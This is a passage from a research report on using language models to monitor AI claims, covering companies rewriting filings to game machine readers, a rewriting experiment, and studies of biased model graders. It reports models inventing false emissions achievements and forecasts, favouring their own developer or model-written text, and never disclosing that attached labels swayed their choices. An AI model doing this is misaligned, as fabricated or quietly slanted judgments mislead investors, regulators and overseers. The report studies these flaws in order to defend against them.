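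Three AI safety researchers rated two of the nine pairs. The models' ratings differed from theirs by 1 to 2 points on average. That is a poor result, because a program that always answered "2" would have been off by only about 1.1 points, based on the experts' published ratings. The ratings also varied more between models than between experts.

The experts agreed well with one another, but they had all read the same machine-written summaries, which may have made their ratings more similar. The test also left out the extraction step. If ChatGPT-5.2 missed a country's only passage on data quality, the similarity score for that topic would automatically be 0, and the error would look like a difference in policy. The five models were open-weight, some were small, and none had worked examples to follow, so a stronger model with a detailed rubric could do better. Semitsu and colleagues recommend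 their system for drafting comparisons that people then review.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) use a language model to classify documents in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. They first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. They then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to label more than 950 documents by the risks each one covers, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The collection has since grown to more than 1,000 documents.

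One of the headline results is unreliable. CSET lists "governance failure" first among the most covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative team warns on one page of its *AI Governance Map* that the model misapplies this category and that the finding cannot be used, but another page repeats the ranking without the warning. The team also found that the model tends to mark a document as covering a risk when it only contains language about governance. Nearly every law contains such language, so this error recurs across the whole archive, and adding more documents won't average it out.

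Six documents were too few to measure accuracy for each of the many risks on the map, and some risks may not have appeared in the test. The MIT team describes its results as indicative and is still working on a systematic validation. Until that is finished, the map is useful for finding laws that may address a risk, but it is a poor basis for claims about how many laws do so.

### Pledges that nobody priced or dated

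Most checks on government promises have been about whether agencies filed the documents they were supposed to, as in the audit of US inventories and the search for Australian statements. It is harder to test a summit declaration or an action plan against what a government later did, and the wording often makes it impossible.

Suppose a government pledges at a summit to "expand public computing power for AI research". Its next budget may allocate money for this, but that doesn't show the money was spent. A contract shows that the government ordered the computers, and an audit report can show whether researchers are using them. But the pledge gives no amount or date, so the government could buy one machine and claim success, or buy none and say the expansion is still to come.

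Some national AI strategies include their own measures of success. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists documents from twelve countries and finds that only nine rely on indicators or plan to define some. Even when the indicators are clear, data for them is often scarce. A checker can at least record which goals have an indicator, a baseline and a deadline.

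Governments also differ from companies in what they are allowed to keep secret. Australia's rules exclude the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, which probably have some of the most consequential uses of AI. Text analysis can't find statements that exempt bodies never publish, so a national total should name those bodies.

Language is another obstacle. Most documents in AGORA are in English and come from the United States, and Semitsu and colleagues ran their test only in Japanese. For *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of strategies in the Gulf, researchers needed an English–Arabic glossary of AI terms and had to convert about 17 percent of the text from scanned images, with an estimated error rate below 5 percent. If 5 percent of words were wrong, a 20-word commitment would contain one error on average, possibly in the word "not" or the year of a deadline.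 A team that works across languages needs a separate audit sample for each language.

Researchers who study AI washing can compare what a company says about AI with its later stock returns, but government agencies have no share price to compare their claims with. However, governments publish budgets and many of their contracts, answer to auditors, and often have to respond to requests for documents. These sources are slower than a market, but they are better evidence of whether a particular system exists.

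### When a government checks itself

Governments have begun to analyse their own documents with language models. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (Maiya, 2025) describes such work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre funded by the US government. Its software can run models on the centre's own computers, which keeps sensitive documents away from outside companies but doesn't make the analysis independent of the government.

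An agency that grades itself could choose the documents, model and prompt that give the result it wants, just as a company could. Government scientists can still be critical. Three of AITS-101's six researchers list an affiliation with CSIRO, the Australian government's science agency, and their findings are unflattering. But they chose their own questions and published their data, which an agency grading itself might not do.

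Buying the model adds a second conflict of interest. Many Australian agencies, including the Digital Transformation Agency, name Microsoft 365 Copilot as a main use of AI in their statements. If the Digital Transformation Agency used Copilot to grade those statements, a Microsoft customer would be using a Microsoft product to check claims about that product. A regulator has a similar problem when it uses a model from a company it oversees. It may hesitate to restrict a supplier it depends on, and the supplier has a reason to keep the regulator happy.

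Open records reduce both problems. In March 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency published a central list of links to the statements, so anyone can now run the same analysis with a different model. But the agency publishes no history of the changes, and each statement remains on a website that its author controls. If a government graded its agencies, outsiders could repeat the work only if they had its prompts, its labels and copies of the documents as they stood when they were graded. Dated copies of the Australian statements exist because someone outside the government saves them every day.

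## How companies rewrite disclosures for machine readers

Once companies know that investors or regulators read their documents by machine, they have a reason to change whatever the machine measures. Suppose a screen flags every company whose annual report says it has "deployed AI". Of 100 companies, all 20 that have working systems use the phrase, and so do 10 of the other 80, so two-thirds of the flags are correct. If 30 more companies without working systems learn about the screen and add the phrase, only a third of the flags are correct, although no company's use of AI has changed. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

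In the example, a monitoring team relying on a human audit sample from before the change would still estimate the screen's precision at 67 percent when it had dropped to 33 percent. The team therefore needs a new audit sample for each reporting year.

### Who reads company filings

The best-documented case of companies adapting to machine readers predates today's language models. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines how US companies changed their filings as more investors began to process them with software. The figures below come from its June 2022 draft.

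"How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening" uses the SEC's logs, which show the internet address behind each download from EDGAR between 2003 and mid-2017. It counts an address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day, and adds requests from known web crawlers. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports in the first week after publication rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39 to 78 percent. A download doesn't prove that software analysed the text, so the count is an upper limit on machine reading. But the heaviest downloaders among large investors were Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, hedge funds known for algorithmic trading.

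Cao, Jiang and colleagues estimated how many machines a company could expect to read its next filing by averaging the machine downloads of its filings over the previous four quarters. They also used two measures that don't depend on download logs. One is the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. The other is the share of working-age people with IT degrees in the states where the company's investors are headquartered. A company has little influence over where its investors are based, so this measure makes it less likely that some other feature of the company explains the results.

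Companies with more machine readers produced filings that were easier for software to process, for example with tables that are simple to separate from the text. When machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the machine readability score was 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher. Other downloads had no such relationship. This adaptation is harmless, and it helps anyone who builds a monitoring system.

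### What changed after 2011

Changes in wording are more worrying. Loughran and McDonald's list of negative finance words appeared in a journal in 2011 and became a leading tool for software that measures tone. Cao, Jiang and colleagues compared filings from before and after that year. The table shows how much more the wording changed after 2011 at companies with one standard deviation more machine downloads (about six times as many). The ranges cover two versions of the analysis.

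| Type of word | Average per 100 words | Extra change after 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, Loughran and McDonald's list | 1.63 | −0.09 to −0.11 |
| Negative, older Harvard list | 4.04 | +0.02 to +0.05 |
| Litigation ("claimant", "tort") | 0.97 | −0.10 |
| Uncertainty ("approximate", "contingency") | 1.43 | −0.03 to −0.04 |
| Weak commitment ("possibly", "could") | 0.52 | −0.05 to −0.06 |
| Strong commitment ("always", "must") | 0.30 | −0.01 |

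A 40,000-word report with the average share of negative words would have 650 words from the new list. The extra change removes 35 to 44 of them. Words on the older Harvard list did not become rarer, perhaps because some writers used them to replace synonyms on the new list.

The drop of about a tenth in words like "could" matters for anyone who grades AI claims by how firmly a company commits itself, because a company can delete "could" from a sentence about its AI plans without becoming more committed to them.

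The timing suggests that the list caused the change. Companies with many machine readers and companies with few followed the same trend until 2010 and diverged after 2011. The cutoff is approximate because Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009, although few researchers cited it before 2011.

The decline in negative words was larger at companies that were about to raise a lot of money, although this difference is only weakly significant. The decline was smaller in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, where an overly positive report can be expensive. These results match the paper's theory, in which a company makes its tone more positive until the gain in its share price no longer justifies the added risk of lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Without that risk, every company would write positively and investors would learn nothing from the tone.

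The words "restatement", "misstatement" and "restructuring" were among those that became rarer across all filings. This could be because fewer bad events happened after the financial crisis, so Cao, Jiang and colleagues controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives. The main result held.

They also found that negative tone predicted share returns less well after 2011. Goodhart's law would predict this, but trading signals often weaken after researchers publish them, simply because more investors trade on them.

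A second test used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that classifies whole sentences instead of counting words. After its release, companies with more AI-equipped investors reduced their share of negative sentences more than other companies did. This evidence is weaker, because the data include only one year after the release. Companies also can't have been writing for the finance version of BERT that the researchers used to measure tone, because it dates from 2020.

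Managers may also adapt how they speak. In recordings of 43,462 conference calls, managers at companies with more machine readers sounded more positive to voice-analysis software. Luke Ellis, then head of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid phrases that algorithms might pick up.

### Writing for language models

There is less evidence about today's models. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down information that executives don't want to highlight. The article does not name any of these companies or estimate how many there are.

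Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students try to get more favourable answers about a company from a language model. They can move the paragraphs of the company's disclosure around but can't rewrite them. This can work because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias. The exercise shows that the method is feasible, but not that companies use it. Reordering should affect a system that labels short passages one at a time less than one that processes the whole report at once.

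Vendors openly advise companies on writing for machine readers, as in DFIN's *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026). Such advice can be legitimate, since a clear table helps both people and machines. But documents can also carry text aimed at the model instead of the human reader.

Companies can also respond to machine readers by disclosing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, which the accounting professor Jeremy Bertomeu has presented, compares two groups of companies before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The first group had analysts with technical skills or degrees, who are more likely to use AI, and the second did not. After the launch, managers in the first group became less likely to issue forecasts about their companies, by 19.8 percent of the average probability. The two groups had shown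 no difference in trend before the launch.

The study's explanation is that when a company publishes no forecast, a model may invent one, and investors may not notice that the company gave none. When the researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 about forecasts 10,000 times, it often supplied one that the company had never made. But the study can't rule out other explanations. The AI boom may have affected companies that attract technical analysts differently from the rest, which could have made forecasting harder for them.

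A language model monitoring AI claims could fill gaps with plausible text and so credit a company with disclosures it never made. Requiring a quotation for every positive answer prevents most of these errors. The system should also record topics that a company has stopped covering.

### When a model does the rewriting

An experiment with climate reports shows how much rewriting can raise a score. *Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score what companies said about their emissions targets and progress. The statements came from about 1,400 European companies' reports to CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate disclosures. CDP had put 147 of these companies on its A-List of climate leaders, so a good scoring method should generally rank them above the others.

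The model scored answers in two ways. In the first, it rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. In the second, it compared an answer with 24 others, one at a time, and chose the better of each pair, and the score was the expected percentage of wins. The instructions for both methods were to ignore length.

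The same model then rewrote the answers of 100 companies that were not on the A-List to make them sound greener, three times with different restrictions. In the table, the gap is the difference between these companies' scores and the A-List's, as a share of the whole scale.

| Version | Rating (1–5) | Gap | Win rate (0–100) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 0.17 | 48.2 | 0.24 |
| Rewritten, no new facts, same length | 3.20 | 0.11 | 50.8 | 0.18 |
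| Rewritten, no new facts | 3.52 | 0.03 | 58.7 | 0.11 |
| Rewritten freely | 3.59 | 0.02 | 61.8 | 0.08 |

No answer rose from a 1 to a 4, but most companies had started with similar ratings, so small increases were enough to make ordinary companies look like leaders. With free rewriting, the gap in ratings nearly disappeared.

Pairwise comparison kept a third of its original gap after free rewriting, while the rating method kept about an eighth. The gaps shrank by similar amounts, so the advantage came mainly from pairwise comparison's wider initial gap. Win rates are also relative. If other companies rewrote their answers, a company that left its own alone would drop, even though the average would stay at 50. The method could therefore push honest companies to rewrite their reports too.

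Some of the gains came from false statements. One company had written only that it aimed to cut its use of refrigerant gas by 25 percent. In the free version, the model invented a claim that the company had already achieved a 10 percent reduction. It also made up figures in several answers when told not to, so the third row of the table reflects both better writing and falsehoods. The second row is the best estimate of what better writing alone can do, and even in that row about a third of the gap in ratings disappeared.

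Longer rewrites tended to score higher, by about 0.125 points for every 10 percent of added length. But when Chuang and colleagues doubled the length of the answers by repeating them word for word, most ratings fell. The higher scores apparently came from the added sentences, not the word count. Many of those sentences were vague statements about environmental stewardship, and some rewrites replaced useful information with them.

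Other edits only corrected the English of companies from countries where it isn't the main language. If such edits raise a score, the original score partly measured how well the company wrote English.

These results come from one small model that graded its own rewriting. Nobody graded the rewritten answers by hand, and models may give higher scores to text written by models. The same experiment on AI claims would be inexpensive. A team could rewrite 100 passages from annual reports, have people confirm that the facts had not changed, and publish how far the scores moved. It should do this before it publishes any ranking.

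### Defences

Comparing a filing with earlier ones is the easiest defence to automate, and Bloomberg Government reports that investors already use AI to find changes between years. When a company's score rises, the monitoring tool can list the new facts in the text, such as an AI system, a date or a figure. If there are none, the company has probably only reworded its claims. This doesn't help with a company's first filing, or with a company that has always written for machines. The comparison also has to cover many changes, and research cited by Cao, Jiang and colleagues found that the number from one annual report to the next grew more than twelvefold between 2005 and 2017.

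A rubric can also give credit only for figures and named systems. Specific descriptions of current uses carry information that general statements don't, as Karasan concludes. Under a looser rubric, any company can earn points by writing "We use AI across our operations." But "Since March, software from our supplier has sorted 60 percent of the invoices at our Leeds office" is either true or false, and a company that invents it takes a legal risk. Negative words fell less in industries with more lawsuits, which suggests that such risks do restrain companies. The Leeds sentence could still be true but misleading if that office handles only 1 percent of the company's invoices, so the rubric should also ask what share of the whole business each figure covers.

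Keeping some criteria secret makes it harder to write for them. The break after 2011 suggests that publishing a measure can speed up gaming. But secrecy doesn't protect the criteria for long when companies can run their drafts through the same commercial models that investors use. A company can try ten versions of a paragraph and keep the one that scores best without seeing the criteria.

Evidence from outside the document is the strongest defence, because rewriting a report doesn't change a company's hiring or patents. Companies can manipulate some of this evidence too, such as by adding "AI" to existing job titles. A contract with a supplier or a customer's account of how the product works is harder to fake. This evidence takes longer to collect, so it is best used on the companies whose scores rose most without new facts in their reports.

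### Should the criteria be public?

Companies have a fair claim to know how others will grade them, especially if a regulator uses the grades. They can't challenge a grade without knowing the rule behind it. Secret criteria may also favour large companies, which can pay consultants to work out what earns a high grade.

Publishing criteria encourages companies to game them, but this isn't always harmful. If a rubric gives points for naming AI suppliers and companies name them just to get the points, readers still learn who the suppliers are. IBM scored much higher on the Foundation Model Transparency Index after it followed the format of the sample answers, and part of that gain may come from similarly useful disclosures. Gaming is harmful when a company can meet a criterion by changing only its wording, for example by sounding confident or giving an impression of completeness. A team should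 remove such criteria rather than keep them secret.

CDP publishes its scoring method for every question but not each company's score on each question. Companies can therefore see what CDP expects, but outsiders can't check the individual scores. Chuang and colleagues had to use the A-List as a rough substitute for those scores.

For AI claims, it is better to publish the criteria in advance and the grades afterwards, with the quotations that support them. Until the scoring is finished, the team can withhold the model, the exact prompt and the list of companies that people will check by hand. This seems to conflict with Baumann and colleagues' advice to register the model and prompt in advance, but the team can register them privately by depositing a dated copy with a third party before scoring begins, then release it with the results. Companies could then tune their next reports to that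 prompt, so the team should use a new one each year and rescore the previous year's documents with it, so that differences caused by the prompt aren't mistaken for changes in the companies.

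## Bias when an AI model judges claims about AI

AI companies build the models that do the grading, so a monitoring system can give skewed results even if no company tries to game it. Three biases could each distort different verdicts.

| Bias | Verdicts it would distort |
|---|---|
| Toward the model's own developer | Rankings of AI developers, and decisions on whether a developer kept a promise |
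| Toward AI in general | Whether a claimed benefit of AI is plausible, and whether a company exaggerates |
| Toward text written by models | Grades for clarity or quality, if some companies draft with a model and others don't |

These biases favour particular companies or claims, whereas ordinary labelling errors can affect any company. The biases matter less for simple labels, such as whether a sentence describes a plan or a working system, because the answer is in the text.

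### Favouring the model's own developer

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) tests whether a model's preferences influence answers that should be neutral. In one test, a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop in the next five years. A lower probability makes the investment look better. For each of three wordings, the researchers changed only the company's name, using six companies and collecting 1,000 answers for each combination.

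| Model | Change in probability when the user names the model's own developer | Range across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 points | −8.1 to −5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 | −4.9 to −1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | −3.7 to −0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 0 | −0.7 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | About 0 | −0.7 to +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 | +0.5 to +1.7 |

The Claude models favoured Anthropic, the GPT models showed no consistent bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. The wording of the question made a large difference, and with one version Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no bias.

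A model might legitimately give different answers if it took the question to be about how well the named company would survive a crash. A second test avoids this problem. The user quotes a social media post that criticises language models and tags an AI company, then asks how likely language models from *any* company are to lead to artificial general intelligence. The tag should make no difference, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, and Gemini gave one about 3.9 points lower when the post tagged Google, mostly because of one wording.

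The third test is closer to collecting evidence for a monitoring system. A user has an interesting job and an offer of a better-paid but duller one, and asks for relevant research papers with short summaries. One relevant paper argues that employees can make dull jobs more meaningful by reshaping them. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50 percent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more supportive of taking the offer when the offer came from Anthropic.

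Checking the citations would not reveal this bias, because the papers can all be real and relevant. Similarly, a model gathering evidence about broken promises could return genuine quotations but choose more favorable ones for its own developer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index faced this risk when its Claude-based agent searched Anthropic's documents, although the team's own search and scoring limited any effect.

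### Grading answers with false labels

Betley and colleagues also had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. A fair grader would choose each label 25 percent of the time.

Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37 percent of cases on mathematical proofs and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26 percent. Codex favoured the GPT-4o label over the Claude Opus 3 label on everyday questions but treated the two equally on proofs. Both agents also preferred answers labelled with larger models over those labelled with smaller ones, and this preference was stronger than the one for their own company's labels.

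The agents may have believed that some of the named models were better. When the researchers asked for ratings directly, Claude's ratings for proofs matched its choices. For everyday questions, though, Claude rated GPT-4o above Claude Opus 3 but still chose the Claude label more often. Either explanation is a problem for monitoring, because a document's grade could depend on the name attached to it rather than on its content.

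In 250 runs per agent on each set of questions, the agents never mentioned using the labels in the text they showed the user. In the investment test, Claude models often noted a conflict of interest but rarely said that it had affected the estimate. In the job test, most models mentioned a possible bias in less than 1 percent of answers. The exception was Claude Fable 5, which mentioned a possible conflict in 55 percent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic.

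These results don't give a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude. A model with no measured bias may still have a preference for its developer that these questions don't reveal. The effects were small, and newer models generally showed less bias. But even a small bias could matter in a close ranking, such as SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, where Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point.

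### Preference follows the assigned identity

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran 72 experiments with eight models. In the basic test, a model receives a list of positive and negative words and writes one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each word. On ChatGPT's website, 98 percent of GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT over Gemini. Through the programming interface that most researchers use, 53 percent did, which is not a detectable preference.

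The likely reason is that the website gives the model hidden instructions that begin by telling it that it is ChatGPT. When the researchers added one such line through the programming interface, 94 percent of the answers favoured GPT, compared with 0.2 percent when the line identified the model as Gemini. GPT-4o also favoured OpenAI over Google in 98 percent of answers when told it was ChatGPT and in 10 percent when told it was Gemini.

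The assigned identity also affected ratings. In one experiment, a hospital asks GPT-4o to rate a medical chatbot's safety on a seven-point scale. The descriptions differ only in which company's model powers the chatbot and which powers a competing product.

| GPT-4o is told that it is | GPT-powered chatbot | Gemini-powered chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 | +0.15 |
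| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 | −0.55 |

The false identity shifted the comparison by 0.70 points. In 20 of 24 comparisons of job candidates, security software and chatbots, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity. The differences were often smaller than a quarter of a point.

A monitoring team should therefore not tell the grader which model it is, and should publish its full instructions. Withholding the model's identity may not be enough with newer models. In the investment test by Betley and colleagues, Claude models wrote that they worked for Anthropic, although the user's question did not say so. The word test forces a choice between two names, so its very large effects don't predict how much a grade on a detailed rubric would change.

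None of these studies had a model grade its own developer's safety framework or disclosures. The closest evidence is the chatbot ratings and the mislabelled answers, which make such a bias plausible but give no estimate of its size.

### Favouring AI in general

For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in three experiments. In the first, they asked the models to recommend five investments, fields of study, careers or kinds of company to start. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists and was usually first when it appeared. This measures how prominent AI is in the answers but doesn't prove bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear. The prompts also asked for the current "top" or "most promising" options, which may encourage models to name AI.

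The second experiment compared the models' salary estimates with official US records. The researchers matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0 percent for the AI jobs and 3.5 percent for the others. Adjusted for the matching, the gap was 7.5 percentage points.

Trabelsi and colleagues swapped only the titles in 495 pairs of jobs. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2 percent, while the real AI jobs in these pairs paid 2.7 percent more than their matches. The models therefore exaggerated a real difference, and the excess was about 7.3 percent (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.073).

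In the third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university programmes awarded in a year. Relative to the real numbers, their estimates were 28 percent higher for AI programmes than for similar programmes in other areas of computing (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 46 percent). Compared with computer science alone, the difference was 39 percent. Because the comparison programmes were also in computing, general enthusiasm for technology is a less likely explanation. All 11 models showed a bias toward AI in both the salary and degree experiments.

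The same tendency could make a model too ready to believe companies' claims about AI, though the experiments didn't ask models to judge such claims. If an insurer writes that AI cut the cost of handling insurance claims by 30 percent, a model that overestimates AI may rate the statement as plausible without evidence. A team could test for this by having the model rate the plausibility of the original sentence and of a version that replaces "AI" with "new software". A higher rating for the AI version would suggest bias, unless AI is in fact more likely to produce such savings. The team would therefore need cases with known results, like the salary records.

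### Favouring text written by models

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films. The two texts in each pair described the same item, but one was written by a person and the other by a model. Human research assistants chose between the same pairs without knowing who had written the texts. The table shows how often each group chose the item that GPT-4 had described.

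| Type of text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% |

Human judgments are the baseline here because a model's text might be better. The gap for products is too large to dismiss easily, but only 13 people took part, six for each type of text. The models were also old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

This design doesn't show whether each model prefers its own writing or whether they all like the same texts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the study's data to separate the two. The same five models had written the texts and chosen between them, giving 25 writer-judge pairs for each type of text. Żatuchin compared the five pairs in which a model judged its own text with the other 20. Models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8 percent of the time and other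 models' descriptions 77.5 percent of the time.

Across all three types of text, the extra preference for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin also tried all 120 possible ways of matching models to the writing counted as their own, and 17 of them produced a difference at least as large. The study would almost certainly have detected an extra preference of five points, but could easily have missed one of three or less. Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a commercial interest.

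Other tasks have produced different results. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports that models screening résumés preferred the ones they had written themselves to those written by humans or other models, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). Żatuchin also cites a 2026 study in which models favoured text from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The shared taste is therefore better established than models' preference for their own text, which seems to depend on the model and the task.

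If language models share a preference for model-written text, any company that drafts its annual report with one would benefit, whichever model the monitoring team uses. This preference could also explain part of the rise in scores when GPT-4o-mini rewrote companies' climate reports. If Anthropic drafted its framework with Claude and a team graded it with Claude, a preference for model-written text could add to a preference for the model's developer.

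The order of the texts also causes errors. In the runs where the order was recorded, models chose the first text between 11 and 92 percent of the time. A system that compares two companies' passages should therefore present each pair in both orders.

### Separating bias from quality

If Claude gives Anthropic's framework the highest grade, that alone is not evidence of bias, because SaferAI's human graders ranked it first too. Measuring bias requires an independent estimate of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores for this in a regression:

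model's score = *α* + *δ* + *β* × human score + *γ* × own + *λ* × family + *η* + error

Here *α* is a constant, *δ* measures how lenient the grader is, and *β* measures how closely its scores follow the human scores. "Own" is 1 if the grader wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so *γ* is the extra score it gives its own answers. "Family" is 1 if another model from the same family wrote the answer, and *η* adjusts for the quality being graded, such as completeness. In a simulated example with *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.25, people score two answers 0.5 each, while the grader gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

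Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the method to 5,364 answers from nine models, with three human raters per answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The bias was only about 0.02 in size, but most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, so it could change which model came first.

If this were applied to safety frameworks, "own" would mean that the grader's developer published the document. But each developer has only one current framework, so *γ* for Claude would depend entirely on how Claude and the human graders differed over a single document. The 65 criteria for grading the framework would not provide 65 independent tests, because a strength or weakness in the document could affect many of them.

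Human scores are expensive, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced them with the combined verdict of three strong models. Judged by this verdict, Qwen2.5-72B underrated its own answers in one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3 percent of the time, while the combined verdict preferred them 54.5 percent of the time. Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0 percent of the time, so comparing only the two models' judgments would have made Qwen look slightly biased in its own favour.

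The substitute works only if the three models' biases are small or cancel out. That assumption may be reasonable when measuring whether a model favours itself. It would fail for a bias toward AI in general, because the models that set the standard probably share that bias.

### A swap test

A swap test avoids the need to measure quality by keeping the text the same:

1. Choose passages that any AI developer could have written, such as a promise to let outsiders test its models.
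2. Make copies that differ only in the company's name. Use several real developers and an invented one.
3. Have each model grade every copy repeatedly, in a fresh session each time, with the same instructions.
4. Calculate the bias as the mean score under the developer's own name minus the mean score under the other names.

The invented results below are for models from developers A, B and C, on a scale from 0 to 100.

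| Name on the passage | A's model | B's model | C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 65 | 65 |
| B | 61 | 62 | 62 |
| C | 62 | 60 | 59 |
| Invented company | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| Own name minus mean of others | +7 | +1 | −3 |

A's model gives its own developer 7 extra points. But the models from B and C also score A's name 5 points above the average of the other names, perhaps because A has a good reputation. That leaves only about 2 points that are specific to A's model. All 7 points are still errors if the grade is meant to reflect only the text, so a team should report both the 7 and the 2.

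The number of runs needed to detect a bias depends on the size of the bias and on how much scores vary between runs. With a standard deviation of 10 points, about 21 runs per name would detect a 7-point bias 80 percent of the time. Detecting a 2-point bias as reliably would take about 260 runs per name.

Grading one passage repeatedly measures the bias only for that passage, and the investment test shows how much the wording can matter. With 250 runs per name, it would be better to grade 50 passages five times each, using several versions of the instructions. The analysis should treat each passage, rather than each run, as an independent observation. Żatuchin found that treating every choice as independent made the own-model preference for film summaries look highly significant, while a more suitable test gave only weak evidence for it.

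### Why hiding the name may not be enough

Removing the company's name works best when the name is separate from the text, as it was in the file of labelled answers. The wording of a famous safety framework can still identify the company that wrote it. Anthropic's refers to "AI Safety Levels" and Google DeepMind's to "Critical Capability Levels". Even without these terms, a model may recognise a distinctive passage, because people have quoted and discussed these documents online and it has probably seen both the text and the commentary during training.

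Recognition also weakens the swap test. If a team puts OpenAI's name on Anthropic's framework, Claude may still associate the text with Anthropic. The scores could then be the same under both names even if Claude favours Anthropic. A team can check for recognition by asking the model, in a separate session, which of twelve companies wrote the passage. Guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time, so a much higher rate would show that the model can identify the company without its name. Newly written passages avoid the problem, but they don't show how the model treats the real framework.

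Rewriting all the documents in one style could make it harder for the judging model to recognise whose they are. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite pairs of answers in one style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias toward its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. But a rewrite of a safety framework could turn "will" into "may", which would change the promise. Replacing only the distinctive terms is safer, and a person should compare the result with the original.

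### Instructions to be fair

Telling a model to be fair does not always remove its bias. In the labelled-answer test, Betley and colleagues told the agents to "load only the columns appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer quality". This removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A stricter instruction to load only the questions and answers removed it in both, probably because the agents no longer saw the labels.

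Lehr and colleagues told models to be "neutral and unbiased" but left the names visible. The share of ratings that favoured the option matching the model's assigned identity fell only from 65.6 to 64.9 percent. A team should therefore have its software remove the names before the model sees the text.

### Graders from several developers

Averaging the scores of models from different developers can cancel opposite biases, but not a shared one. Suppose a document from developer A deserves a score of 60. If A's model gives it 70 and a competitor's model gives it 50, the average is correct. If both models give it 70 because both favor AI companies, the average is 10 points too high.

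| Situation | A's model | B's model | C's model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A's model favours A, and the others mark A down | 66 | 57 | 57 | 60 |
| The same, but all three also favour AI by 5 points | 71 | 62 | 62 | 65 |

In the second row, the errors of +6, −3 and −3 add up to zero. In the third, every score is 5 points too high, so the average is too. Adding more models with the same bias would not help. A shared bias is to be expected when models judge claims about AI in general, because all 11 models in the study by Trabelsi and colleagues leaned the same way. A majority vote, such as the one in the AI Transparency Atlas, has the same weakness.

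Biases toward developers may not cancel out either. If the models from B and C were neutral about A, the average would be 62. A rival's model can also add to the bias, as in the labelled-answer test, where a third agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen, also favoured the Anthropic labels. And if every model gave its own developer 6 extra points, A, B and C would each gain 2 points on average, while a company with no model on the panel would gain nothing.

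A team can avoid this last problem by excluding each company's own model from grading that company. But then different models grade different companies, and a company could score higher because its graders were more lenient. The team should first measure each model's leniency on documents that all the models grade, and correct for it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend estimating each model's bias and subtracting it if human scores are available, and using a mixed panel of models if they aren't.

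### Open models

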